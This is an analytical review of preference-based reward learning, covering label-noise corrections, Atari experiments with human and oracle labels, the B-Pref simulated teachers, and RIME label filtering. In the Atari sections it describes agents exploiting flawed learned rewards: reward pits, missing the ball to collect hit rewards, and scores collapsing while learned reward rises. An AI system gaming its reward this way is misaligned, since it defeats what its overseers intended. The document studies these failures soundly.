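Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10% random answers is a small change to the formula. Let P be the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge prefers A. In 90% of cases the judge follows this probability, and in the other 10% chooses A half the time. The corrected probability is

0.9 · P + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.9P + 0.05.

The correction matters most when the reward model is confident and the label contradicts it. Suppose the model scores segment A well above segment B, but the judge presses the key for B by mistake. The table shows the effect of this wrong label for different leads (A's total score minus B's). "Pull" is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the label pushes the model to reduce the lead.

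| A's lead | Loss without correction | Loss with correction | Pull without correction | Pull with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

The correction caps the loss from a wrong label at −log 0.05, or about 3.0, and the label's influence on training fades as the gap in predicted reward between the two clips becomes large. Without the correction, the loss would grow almost linearly with that gap.

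Suppose the data also contains 99 correct labels on equally obvious pairs, each with a lead of 10. Correct labels on easy pairs have almost no pull, because the model already predicts them. Without the correction, the 99 labels have a combined pull of 0.0045 towards a larger lead, while the single mistake has a pull of 1.00 in the opposite direction, more than 200 times as strong. With the correction, the 99 labels have a combined pull of 0.0043 and the mistake has a pull of 0.0008, so the correct labels together pull about five times as strongly as the mistake.

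The correction also discounts sound judgements along with slips. If the model is confidently wrong about a pair, a correct label will barely change it, and the judge would have to correct it through less extreme pairs. Christiano and colleagues tested several other parts of their method by removing them one at a time, but they didn't test the correction this way, so its benefit in practice is unknown. The programmer who reproduced the method left the correction out because he couldn't see how to make it affect the gradients, though it does affect them when applied inside the loss, as the table shows. In imitation, a software library for reward learning, the correction is available but switched off by default. That is reasonable because the library's documentation lists labels computed from the true reward as the only built-in option, but anyone adding human labels would have to remember to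 switch it on.

Experimental psychologists have long used the same idea. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes how people in perception experiments sometimes get even easy trials wrong because their concentration lapses, which limits their accuracy. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates that a 5% lapse rate caps accuracy at 97.5%, and by the same arithmetic a 10% rate caps it at 95%. Researchers can't tell whether a single wrong answer was a lapse, but they can estimate the lapse rate by including trials so easy that people would get them wrong only through a lapse. Reward-learning researchers could do the same with pairs of clips where the better one is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed their 10% rate instead of measuring it; Ibarz and colleagues later estimated how often their annotators made mistakes.

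### What a single run can establish

Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can end very differently because each starts from a random seed, which sets the network's initial values and the agent's early actions. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated cheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (p = 0.0016). Christiano and colleagues used the same training algorithm on a version of the same task.

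This algorithm's scores vary more on some tasks than on others. Henderson and colleagues report a 95% interval for its average score of 999 to 1,464 on the cheetah and 2,854 to 3,076 on Hopper. These agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues found that learned rewards made training less stable, so single runs with human labels probably vary more than these did.

Averaging a few runs doesn't remove the problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari experiments in which comparing average scores from five runs made a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. In Ibarz and colleagues' results with an oracle and DQN, scores fell when the number of labels doubled, from 7,800 to 5,800 in Qbert and from 4,000 to 3,000 in BeamRider. Extra correct labels should rarely make an agent worse, so at least part of these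 drops is probably due to chance.

A small gap between people and the oracle on any one task is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. A similar gap across most of the Atari games is stronger evidence, because chance alone is unlikely to lower the human run's score in so many games. But the uneven pace of labelling could explain the gap as easily as errors in the labels.

The Enduro run shows that contractors' labels can teach A3C a game it barely learned from the true reward, and luck is a poor explanation for such a large improvement. The failed Qbert run leaves open whether people's labels can teach Qbert, because a single run can fail by chance. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, an account of the independent reproduction, describes three repeats of a run that had worked on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square. Only one of the repeats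 succeeded. Ibarz and colleagues later found that human labels did about as well as an oracle's in Qbert, although their agents also learned from recordings of an expert player.

One of the researchers provided the labels for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because the team was short of time. That person knew how the algorithm worked and what the experiment was meant to show, so those results can't support claims about novices. Neither can the backflip, which the researchers also taught with their own labels, although Leike and colleagues cite it as an example of what a non-expert can teach in as little as 30 minutes.

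## Atari with deliberately wrong labels, 2018

Christiano and colleagues did not establish how much of the contractors' shortfall on Atari came from mistakes. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues tried to determine whether the cause was random mistakes or goals that differ from the game's score. They trained some agents on contractors' labels, some on an oracle's labels, and some on an oracle's labels with a set share deliberately made wrong. If agents trained on oracle labels with the contractors' error rate do as badly as agents trained on the contractors' labels, random mistakes are enough to explain the shortfall. If they do better, the contractors' labels must differ from the oracle's in some other way.

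### The design

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiment: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert and Seaquest. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents seldom find rewards in them by exploring at random. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches chambers for keys and treasure, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018).

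To get past this obstacle, the agents learned from demonstrations, which were recordings of three to nine games played by an expert game tester. Each agent started by copying the expert and kept using the recordings throughout training. The expert was much better at some games than others, averaging about 33,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge but losing at Pong.

Each run lasted 50 million steps, divided into 500 rounds. After every round the software drew random pairs of 1.7-second clips for labelling. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled the full and half schedules. At the researchers' figure of 750 labels an hour, labelling the full schedule takes about nine hours per game.

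The oracle compared the points earned in each clip and, except in Pong, subtracted a penalty when a game ended. The runs with deliberately wrong labels used the full schedule and the same demonstrations as the human runs.

### Where people did worse

The contractors' labels worked better than the oracle's only in BeamRider, probably because people rewarded progress. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and about as good in the other five games.

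In Seaquest and Private Eye, agents trained on people's labels could match those trained on an oracle's because the oracle-trained agents also did badly, so the similar scores don't show that people's labels were good. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, even the oracle-trained agents never learned to surface for air. They scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward. In Private Eye, training on the oracle's preferences made the agent worse than imitating the expert alone.

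Qbert is a better test. The reward model trained on the contractors' labels couldn't distinguish clips in which the agent coloured one tile from clips in which it coloured two, whereas the model trained on the oracle's labels could. But over stretches of 1,000 steps, about 40 times the length of a clip, both learned rewards followed the game's score well, so the agent could learn the game without the fine distinctions that people missed.

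### Checking four possible causes

Ibarz and colleagues had different evidence for each of their four possible causes of a low score.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reward model fits the labels poorly | Its loss during training, and plots of learned reward against true reward |
| The agent fails to maximize the learned reward | No dedicated test, but some runs show agents maximizing it while their game scores fall |
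| The labeller makes mistakes | Oracle runs with a set share of wrong labels |
| The labeller has a different goal | The behaviour that people's labels favoured, and the remaining gap between people and the oracle |

The researchers judged the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss the labels allowed. The loss on a tie is at least log 2, or 0.69, because the best prediction for it is an even split. If 80% of the labels are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.55. The loss came close to this limit in four games, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro it was more than four times the limit, yet the agent played well. Points in Enduro build up continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The reward model did not capture such differences, but it learned that crashes were bad. With oracle labels, the learned reward followed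 the true one reasonably well in most games, so the researchers ruled out poor fit as the main problem.

Their evidence on the second cause comes from an experiment in which they stopped updating the reward model from a successful oracle run and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent collected more and more learned reward while its game score collapsed. The agents were maximizing the learned reward well, so the flaw was in the reward model. In ordinary training, new labels correct such flaws once the agent begins to exploit them.

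This makes the slower pace of human labelling more important. An agent could exploit a flaw for 1.2 million steps before a contractor had a chance to correct it, compared with 100,000 steps for the oracle. The runs with wrong labels kept the oracle's pace, so they don't measure how much damage the delay did.

### What the wrong labels did

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the contractors' mistake rate at 5% to 10%. Adding errors to oracle labels at this rate had only a minor effect in most games. The researchers name only Montezuma's Revenge as significantly harmed.

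| Game | Human labels compared with the oracle's | Harm from 5% to 10% wrong labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Better | Not reported as significant | People rewarded progress, or chance |
| Breakout | Clearly worse | Not reported as significant | A different goal, or chance |
| Pong | Clearly worse | Not reported as significant | A different goal |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Significant | Mistakes and a different goal |
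| Enduro, Hero, Private Eye, Qbert, Seaquest | Similar | Not reported as significant | Little difference to explain |

Pong provides the strongest evidence that random mistakes don't explain the results with human labels. A label that is wrong 10% of the time at random carries about 53% as much information as one that is always right, so 6,800 such labels carry as much information as roughly 3,600 correct ones. An oracle taught the agent Pong with very little feedback in every setup, and the smallest schedule had only 1,133 labels. Random errors at this rate should therefore have left more than enough information, yet agents trained on people's labels still improved substantially when the number of labels doubled.

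A 10% error rate had little effect in most games, but it isn't harmless in general. The reward model included the 2017 allowance for random answers, so it was built to handle errors at about this rate. Rajaram and colleagues cite other experiments in which 10% wrong labels significantly reduced performance. In their own tests on simulated control tasks, some methods lost up to 73% of their score on particular datasets when the error rate rose to 20%.

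The demonstrations may also have hidden some of the damage. In his 2018 summary of the experiment for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah observed that the method tends to follow the demonstrations when they conflict with the preferences. An agent that keeps copying an expert is partly protected from bad labels. But the agents trained by contractors had the same protection, so it doesn't bias the comparison between contractors and the oracle with errors.

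### Why Montezuma's Revenge is so sensitive

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are hundreds of steps apart even when someone plays perfectly, according to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). A clip covers only 25 steps, so most pairs of clips contain no reward and the oracle labels them as ties.

Suppose the agent earns a reward once every 500 steps. Each clip then has a 5% chance of containing one. Of 6,800 random pairs, about 646 contain a reward in exactly one clip, and about 6,137 contain none. Now suppose the labeller makes a mistake on 10% of all pairs, and that a mistake on a tie means picking one of the clips at random. The data then contains:

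- 581 correct preferences for the clip with the reward
- 65 preferences for the wrong clip
- 614 preferences between clips that should have tied

Although 90% of the labels are right, the false preferences outnumber the correct ones. In a game where nearly every pair has a correct winner, the same error rate would leave nine correct preferences for every false one. False preferences between tied clips favor one clip or the other at random, so they partly cancel. But the game has many scenes, and each may appear in too few labels for the errors to cancel completely.

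Ibarz and colleagues don't specify how they made labels wrong. A tie has two equal weights, so swapping them changes nothing. If the researchers only swapped weights, the 614 false preferences would never have appeared, and the harm would have come from the 65 reversed labels, in a game with few informative labels to offset them. Such a test would understate the damage from human mistakes, because people can also see a difference where there is none.

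An agent can also collect a small false reward repeatedly. If the reward model gives 1 for picking up a key but mistakenly gives 0.01 per step for standing on a certain ledge, the agent can earn 5 by standing there for 500 steps, which is more than it gets for picking up the key.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, compared false rewards with missing ones in Montezuma's Revenge and two other environments where rewards are rare. They began with a program that correctly rewarded an agent for completing each step of a task. In one version they removed some of the rewards, and in another they added small, one-time rewards in the wrong places. The false rewards did more harm. They were studying AI models that judge whether a video matches a written instruction, and one such model rewarded agents in Montezuma's Revenge for falling off cliffs. They acknowledge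 that tasks with such rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false ones, but their result supports the view that scarce rewards make a game more vulnerable to wrong judgments, whether people or programs supply them.

### Failures that random errors don't reproduce

Contractors' labels also biased agents' behaviour in consistent ways. For instance, because people valued ball hits above points in Pong and Breakout, an agent could gain reward by missing the ball and then making the easy hit after the restart. If a hit earns 1 and a miss loses only 0.3, a miss followed by an easy hit earns 0.7, which can be better than chasing a difficult ball. Random errors wouldn't produce this preference, because they are as likely to favour a miss as a hit.

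In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' penalty for deaths made the agent passive. Suppose an attempt to reach a key succeeds one time in five and otherwise kills the player. If the key gives a reward of 1 and dying has no penalty, the average reward per attempt is 0.2. If dying has a penalty of 1, the average falls to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the agent does better by standing still. The oracle penalized only the end of the game, which comes after the player has lost several lives.

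Some of these goals may have come from the researchers. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors, as in 2017, to judge only what they could see in the clips. In the 2017 instructions for Breakout, hitting the ball was the first item listed, ahead of breaking blocks, and the general advice for Atari games was that a clip showing a death is "definitely bad". If the 2018 contractors received the same text, they were partly following instructions. This doesn't explain Pong, where the stated goal was to get the ball past the opponent, with no mention of hits. But most 1.7-second clips of Pong probably contain no point, so a hit may have been the best visible evidence of good play.

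In the games that require exploration, contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Rewarding progress had helped in Enduro in 2017, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because the reward model gives it a high reward. For example, if the agent gains reward for each step towards a ladder but doesn't lose as much for each step away, it can walk back and forth forever and never climb.

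The researchers cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) as arguing that people are bad at shaping rewards. That paper found that people's numerical feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, argued that such feedback allows useful training strategies, and introduced an algorithm to learn from it. For example, a teacher may praise a beginner for walking towards the ladder but expect more later. The reward model in the 2018 experiment couldn't represent this change, because it was a single function fitted to all the labels since the start of the run. The method may therefore be partly responsible for the pits.

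Even at the same error rate, the damage depends on which labels are wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made a simulated teacher's errors depend on what the clips contained, such as how similar they were. They trained simulated robots with a method that tries to filter out wrong labels. Some kinds of these errors did much more harm than the same number of random ones, while others were easier to filter out.

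### How much the comparison can support

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they measured the 5% to 10% mistake rate. If they rechecked labels by eye, the figure may be close to the rate of accidental errors. If they compared the labels with the game's score, it also includes deliberate choices based on another goal, such as preferring the clip with more hits. The runs with wrong labels would then have replaced some of those deliberate choices with less harmful random errors. How they treated ties would also change the figure, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, where the oracle rates most pairs as ties but a person may not.

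A low rate of disagreement with the score can also hide a serious problem. If only a tenth of pairs in Pong show anyone winning a point, and contractors choose the wrong clip in half of those, they are wrong on 5% of all pairs, but the reward model learns nothing about points. If the same number of errors were spread evenly over all pairs, 95% of the labels about points would be correct.

The agents' scores are also weak evidence. Each oracle result averages three runs, but the full-schedule human result in each game comes from only one. Scores in Breakout vary widely, depending on whether the agent discovers how to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall of blocks, so a single poor score there could easily be bad luck. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation in Pong, which agents with an oracle learned reliably.

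Plots of learned against true reward test the reward model directly. In the same three games where agents trained on human feedback did worse, the rewards learned from people also failed to follow the game's score. But the plots favour the oracle, because they show its most successful run beside the only human run. The oracle's reward model also had extra, automatically generated labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's. Such labels improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, so they may explain part of the difference there.

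A later Breakout experiment had the opposite result. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that agents trained on recorded gameplay scored an average of 33.5 with crowd workers' labels and 3.0 with simulated ones. Breakout labels from ordinary people are evidently not always worse than simulated ones, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

Yang and colleagues rely on a similar comparison with less support. They concluded that noisy human labels were the main limit on their method in the robot-hand task because their four-legged robot performed worse when labels contained random errors. But label errors affected Montezuma's Revenge differently from the other Atari games, which is a reason to doubt that one task's response to errors applies to another.

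The 2018 paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2018), raised two further doubts. One reviewer couldn't tell whether the human results were worse because the people were inexperienced or because people are generally bad at giving preferences. No experts labelled the clips, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Another reviewer doubted that an oracle is a reasonable stand-in for a person if many pairs of clips differ by only a point or so.

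The researchers also ran no experiment to test whether different goals explained the gap. They simulated mistakes, but inferred the effect of goals from the learned rewards and the part of the gap that mistakes left unexplained. They could have programmed a second oracle to value ball hits in Pong or penalize every death in Montezuma's Revenge, and had it answer without errors at the contractors' pace. If agents trained on its answers had failed in the same ways, the case for different goals would be much stronger.

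## Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues simulated human error only by making a fixed share of an oracle's labels wrong. Three years later, Lee and colleagues built several other kinds of imperfect teacher into their benchmark, B-Pref, because they considered tests with perfect answers unrealistic. Later research on noisy labels relies heavily on these simulated teachers, so its conclusions depend on how closely the teachers' errors resemble people's.

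### How B-Pref answers a comparison

One short program simulates every teacher. It takes two segments and five settings: the rationality constant beta, the flip rate epsilon, a discount gamma, a skip threshold and a tie threshold. It then runs in four steps.

1. **Skip.** It adds up the true reward of each segment. If even the better total is below the skip threshold, it discards the question.
2. **Tie.** If the totals differ by less than the tie threshold, it puts half the weight on each segment.
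3. **Choose.** Otherwise it draws a choice at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability for the chosen beta.
4. **Flip.** With probability epsilon, it records the opposite of that choice.

The discount matters only in the third step, where the total for a segment of H steps becomes

Σ gamma^(H − t) · r(t).

The last step has a weight of 1, the step before it gamma, the one before that gamma squared, and so on. With a gamma of 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps have 65% of the total weight and the first 25 have 7%. This weighting imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended.

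Lee and colleagues define six teachers. Each of the other five changes one of the oracle's settings, which isolates the effect of that change.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Beta infinite, gamma 1, epsilon and both thresholds 0 | Always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | Beta 1 | Errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Epsilon 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten at random |
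| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | Tie threshold above 0 | Declares a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gamma 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The two thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each equals 10% of the average reward the agent currently earns over the length of one segment. If the agent earns 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps, it earns an average of 25 per 50-step segment, so each threshold is 2.5. Once the agent earns 900 per episode, each threshold is 4.5, and the Equal teacher treats a difference of 3 as a tie, where earlier it would have stated a preference.

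### Errors on close pairs and errors anywhere

The Stoc and Mistake teachers both produce wrong labels, but on different pairs. With a beta of 1, Stoc mislabels a pair with probability 1 / (1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the difference between the pair's two total rewards, so its errors are more likely when the gap is small. Mistake's probability of a wrong label does not depend on the gap.

| Gap | Stoc | Stoc, all rewards × 10 | Stoc, all rewards ÷ 10 | Mistake |
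|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 49.8% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.7% | 48.8% | 10% |
| 2.2 | 10.0% | Almost 0 | 44.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 37.8% | 10% |

Stoc is less reliable than the other teacher when the gap is below 2.2 and more reliable above it. Its mistakes also do less damage, since mislabeling two nearly equal clips adds little false information about the reward, while a flipped label on an obvious pair pushes the reward model toward scoring a fall higher than a walk.

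The middle columns show a problem with setting beta to 1. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the best behaviour or the answers of the oracle and the Mistake teacher, but it turns a gap of 0.5 into 5, where Stoc makes almost no errors. Dividing them by ten turns a gap of 5 into 0.5, where Stoc is wrong 38% of the time. Segment length has a similar effect. If one behaviour earns 0.1 more per step, the gap is 5 over 50 steps but 2.5 over 25, and the error rate rises from 0.7% to 7.6%. Lee and colleagues used 50-step segments for walking tasks and 25-step segments for robot arms. They made the skip and tie thresholds adapt to the agent's return because reward scales differ between tasks, but they kept beta at 1 for every task. Results for Stoc therefore can't be compared across tasks unless researchers also report how many labels were wrong.

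Stoc makes exactly the errors that the Bradley-Terry model used in training assumes, so a reward model can in principle recover the true reward from enough of its labels. The Mistake teacher's errors violate that assumption. Lee and colleagues tried to compensate by softening each label, with a weight of 0.95 on the chosen segment and 0.05 on the other, and found only marginal gains. They describe this as following Christiano and colleagues, but the 2017 correction changes the predicted probability, not the label. When the reward model gives one segment a lead of 10, that correction almost eliminates a wrong label's effect on training, whereas softening the label reduces it only from 1.00 to 0.95. The marginal gains are therefore not evidence against the 2017 correction.

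### Which teachers hurt performance

Lee and colleagues tested PrefPPO, their updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE, which some of them had developed earlier. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the teacher gives any feedback, so that the first clips are varied. It also stores all past experience and recalculates the rewards whenever the reward model changes. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave PrefPPO the exploration phase too.

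PEBBLE did better than the other algorithm on most tasks, especially those with robot arms. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers and often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. On Quadruped, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than Oracle did.

Lee and colleagues show these results only in graphs. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *RIME* and give figures for PEBBLE, averaged over five runs. The walking tasks are scored by return, with a maximum of 1,000, and the arm tasks by the percentage of successful attempts. The last column comes from a separate experiment.

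| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 |
| Button Press | 100% | 100% | 99.8% or more | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Hammer | 37.5% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 48.4% | 36.6% |

Making 10% of the labels wrong more than halved the return on Quadruped but made no visible difference on Hammer, where even agents trained on the oracle's labels usually failed. The harm done by a given error rate therefore depends on the task, as it did in Atari.

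The advantage of ties and skips on Quadruped is less certain than the averages suggest. The oracle runs had a standard deviation of 194, so a lead of 123 or 156 over five runs could be due to chance. MRN, a competing algorithm that Cheng and colleagues also tested, did slightly worse with Equal (667) and Skip (653) than with the oracle (683). But Lee and colleagues found the same advantage for PEBBLE in ten runs of their own, and it has a plausible explanation. If two clips earn 25.00 and 25.01, the oracle gives the same label as it would for 25 against 5, and training keeps widening the predicted gap. A tie label instead trains the reward model to predict a small gap, which is more accurate. An error-free teacher that must always choose is therefore not necessarily the best one, and an interface that forces people to choose may discard some of what they know.

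On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned best when it queried pairs on which its reward models were uncertain, even though the Equal teacher marked more of those pairs as ties. If people err most on close pairs, as Stoc does, a strategy that selects such pairs would also collect more wrong answers.

### RIME: filtering and reversing suspect labels

RIME is a version of PEBBLE that tries to detect wrong labels during training. Neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorize the exceptions, so RIME treats a label as suspect if it contradicts the pattern learned so far.

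RIME gives each label a score, −log of the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. This equals the label's loss in ordinary training. Suppose every correct label scores at most 0.1. The model then gives every correct choice a probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905. The opposite choice has at most 0.095, so a wrong label must score at least −log 0.095, or 2.35. In general, if correct labels score at most ρ, wrong ones score at least

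−log(1 − exp(−ρ)), which is roughly −log ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small.

In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the highest score among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a margin to the threshold, because correct labels score high too when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the scores and shrinks to one. RIME then treats labels in three ways:

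- It trains on labels that score below the threshold.
- It reverses labels that score above 6.9, for which the predicted probability is below one in a thousand, and trains on the reversed version.
- It leaves out the rest for the time being.

Such a filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start, since early misjudgements lead to later ones. RIME therefore begins training the reward model during the exploration phase, when no labels exist, by having it predict the agent's bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, RIME's return was 741. It fell to 457 without this early training, to 492 without the threshold and to 693 without the reversals, so the early training contributed as much as the filter.

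The table compares RIME with PEBBLE as the share of randomly reversed labels grows and the number of labels stays the same.

| Task and number of labels | 10% wrong: RIME / PEBBLE | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 99.9% / 93.1% | 92.2% / 21.6% | 38.8% / 17.8% |
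| Hammer, 20,000 | 46.5% / 36.6% | 41.2% / 20.0% | 1.8% / 15.7% |

RIME clearly helps when 20% of the labels are wrong. At 30%, its advantage disappears on two of the four tasks. Cheng and colleagues' main results look better partly because they at least doubled the number of labels once the error rate reached 20%. Extra labels help little at higher error rates. On Walker with 40% wrong labels, increasing the number of labels tenfold, to 10,000, raised the return only from 498 to 555. Those 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 290 correct ones. This is slightly more information than in the 500 labels with 10% errors that produced a return of 909, so the method failed to extract information that the labels contained.

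### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students from unrelated subjects who had no knowledge of robotics. They told the students only that Hopper, a one-legged robot, should learn to do backflips. Each student labelled clips for a RIME agent and a PEBBLE agent trained side by side. The software shuffled the two sets of clips, so the students didn't know which algorithm each clip came from. Each agent could receive up to 100 labels, and the labelling took about five minutes. In the acknowledgements, Cheng and colleagues thank three people for both annotating data and reviewing drafts, so some of the labellers may have been closer to the research than typical novices.

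RIME did significantly better than PEBBLE, and its agents learned to do consecutive backflips, even though nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted a backflip reward that experts had written by hand.

This can hardly be an error rate in the sense of the Mistake teacher, although Cheng and colleagues call it one. A hundred labels with 40% random flips carry as much information as three correct answers, which is very little for teaching a robot a backflip. In simulation, RIME did poorly on Cheetah, a running task, even with 1,000 labels at the same error rate. The students probably disagreed with the written reward mostly on pairs where the answer mattered little, or because they had a different but sensible idea of a backflip. The experiment supports using RIME with novices, but it doesn't show that RIME works by removing their random mistakes.

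### When errors follow the content of the clips

Li and colleagues tested whether RIME also copes with errors that depend on what a clip shows. Their teachers start with the oracle's answer and reverse it with a probability N that can differ for every pair. If N is constant, the result is the Mistake teacher. In other versions, N is high when:

- the two clips are similar, measured either directly from positions and movements or after a neural network has compressed them
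- the robot's joints exert much more force in one clip than in the other
- the reward model currently predicts nearly equal totals
- a weighted mix of these conditions holds

RIME's filter probably works poorly on close pairs. If the reward model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, either label scores 0.69, so RIME can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one. Wrong labels pass the filter, the reward model learns from them, and the filter may later reject correct labels that contradict what the model has learned.

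The table gives the returns of RIME and of PEBBLE, which has no filter, when 20% of the labels are wrong. "Both" mixes the two preceding conditions. Returns are on a different scale for the last three tasks.

| Task | Random: RIME / PEBBLE | Similar clips | Nearly equal predictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 633 / 563 | 658 / 593 | 674 / 628 | 660 / 464 |
| Cheetah | 555 / 584 | 568 / 539 | 455 / 488 | 508 / 634 |
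| Quadruped | 328 / 175 | 278 / 160 | 340 / 206 | 231 / 227 |
| Hammer | 2,616 / 1,608 | 1,066 / 2,023 | 1,212 / 1,811 | 955 / 2,129 |
| Button Press | 3,395 / 1,103 | 2,492 / 1,741 | 2,781 / 1,151 | 3,053 / 1,282 |
| Sweep Into | 1,331 / 217 | 2,093 / 516 | 444 / 187 | 2,325 / 723 |

On Hammer, RIME goes from far ahead to far behind under all three kinds of structured error. On Quadruped, it loses its lead when both conditions apply, but it stays well ahead on Button Press and Sweep Into. The damage is greatest at high error rates. With 40% wrong labels of the mixed kind, RIME's agents on Cheetah earned almost nothing, while PEBBLE's earned 280.

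Li and colleagues emphasize that RIME was often not the best of four algorithms, failing to come first in 94% of the comparisons on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Its 44% success rate on Quadruped is still better than the 25% expected by chance. More fundamentally, RIME showed no consistent lead on Walker even with purely random errors. With a 30% error rate and 1,000 labels, Li and colleagues measured 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE, whereas Cheng and colleagues had measured 741 and 431. Some of the apparent effect of structured errors may be ordinary variation between sets of five or ten runs.

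Structured errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. On Button Press with a 40% error rate, RIME's return was 2,907 when the errors fell on pairs with very different movements of the robot's hand, and 1,238 when they were random. Such structured errors are easy to filter because they share a recognizable feature. Across the three walking and running tasks, structured errors led to lower returns than random ones in 65 of 96 comparisons. But each set of eight comparisons used the same result for random errors, so one unusually high result could make structured errors look worse in all eight.

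Some of these teachers also make more mistakes than a person plausibly would. The version based on nearly equal predictions reverses the closest pairs every time, although someone guessing would get half of them right. It also needs the reward model's current predictions, which a human judge can't see. For one of the mixed versions, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and reported the ones that caused the most difficulty.

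Li and colleagues ran a more convincing test, without programmed errors, in which language models that can interpret images judged how well a pole was balanced on a cart. The smallest model got 45.8% of its answers wrong, mostly on pairs in which the pole leaned at similar angles. The agent still learned the task reasonably well, with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better). When the same share of errors was random, it failed completely, with a return of −2,237. An error rate near 50% can therefore be tolerable if the errors fall on pairs that hardly differ. This may also explain how the students managed to teach the backflip, although their reported disagreement rate doesn't show which pairs they disagreed on.

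### Annotators who are not equally reliable

The teachers so far act as a single judge, but real datasets combine the work of many people. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated a pool of 100 annotators and picked one at random to answer each question. Each annotator had a beta of 1, 5 or infinity, a flip rate between 0 and 20%, a discount between 0.8 and 1, and its own threshold for ties. The paper's method ignores who gave which label. It strongly restricts how far the reward model's internal representations can vary, which keeps the predicted rewards in a narrow range and stops contradictory labels from making them swing. Despite the title, the annotators had identical preferences, since they all judged by the same true reward and differed only in how they departed from it.

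Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do use the annotator's identity. Their method learns one trust value for each annotator together with a shared reward model, and predicts that the annotator will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−trust × gap)),

where the gap is A's predicted total minus B's. Trust works like a beta that can be negative. If A leads by 2, an annotator with a trust of 1 picks A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 picks it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 picks it 12% of the time. The last annotator is nearly always wrong and therefore very informative, because reversing the answers makes them right.

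In the main experiments, one of four simulated annotators systematically preferred the worse segment. On Sweep Into, the method reached a success rate of about 85%, roughly twice RIME's, while PEBBLE stayed near zero. The gap narrowed when that annotator answered at random instead. No two annotators judged the same pair of segments, so the method could not take a majority vote on each pair.

It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which annotators are reversed. Flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged but trains the agent to do the opposite of the task. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so that the majority determines the initial direction. In tests without an agent, this worked in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one reversed, and in none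 of the 200 runs with one reliable and three reversed.

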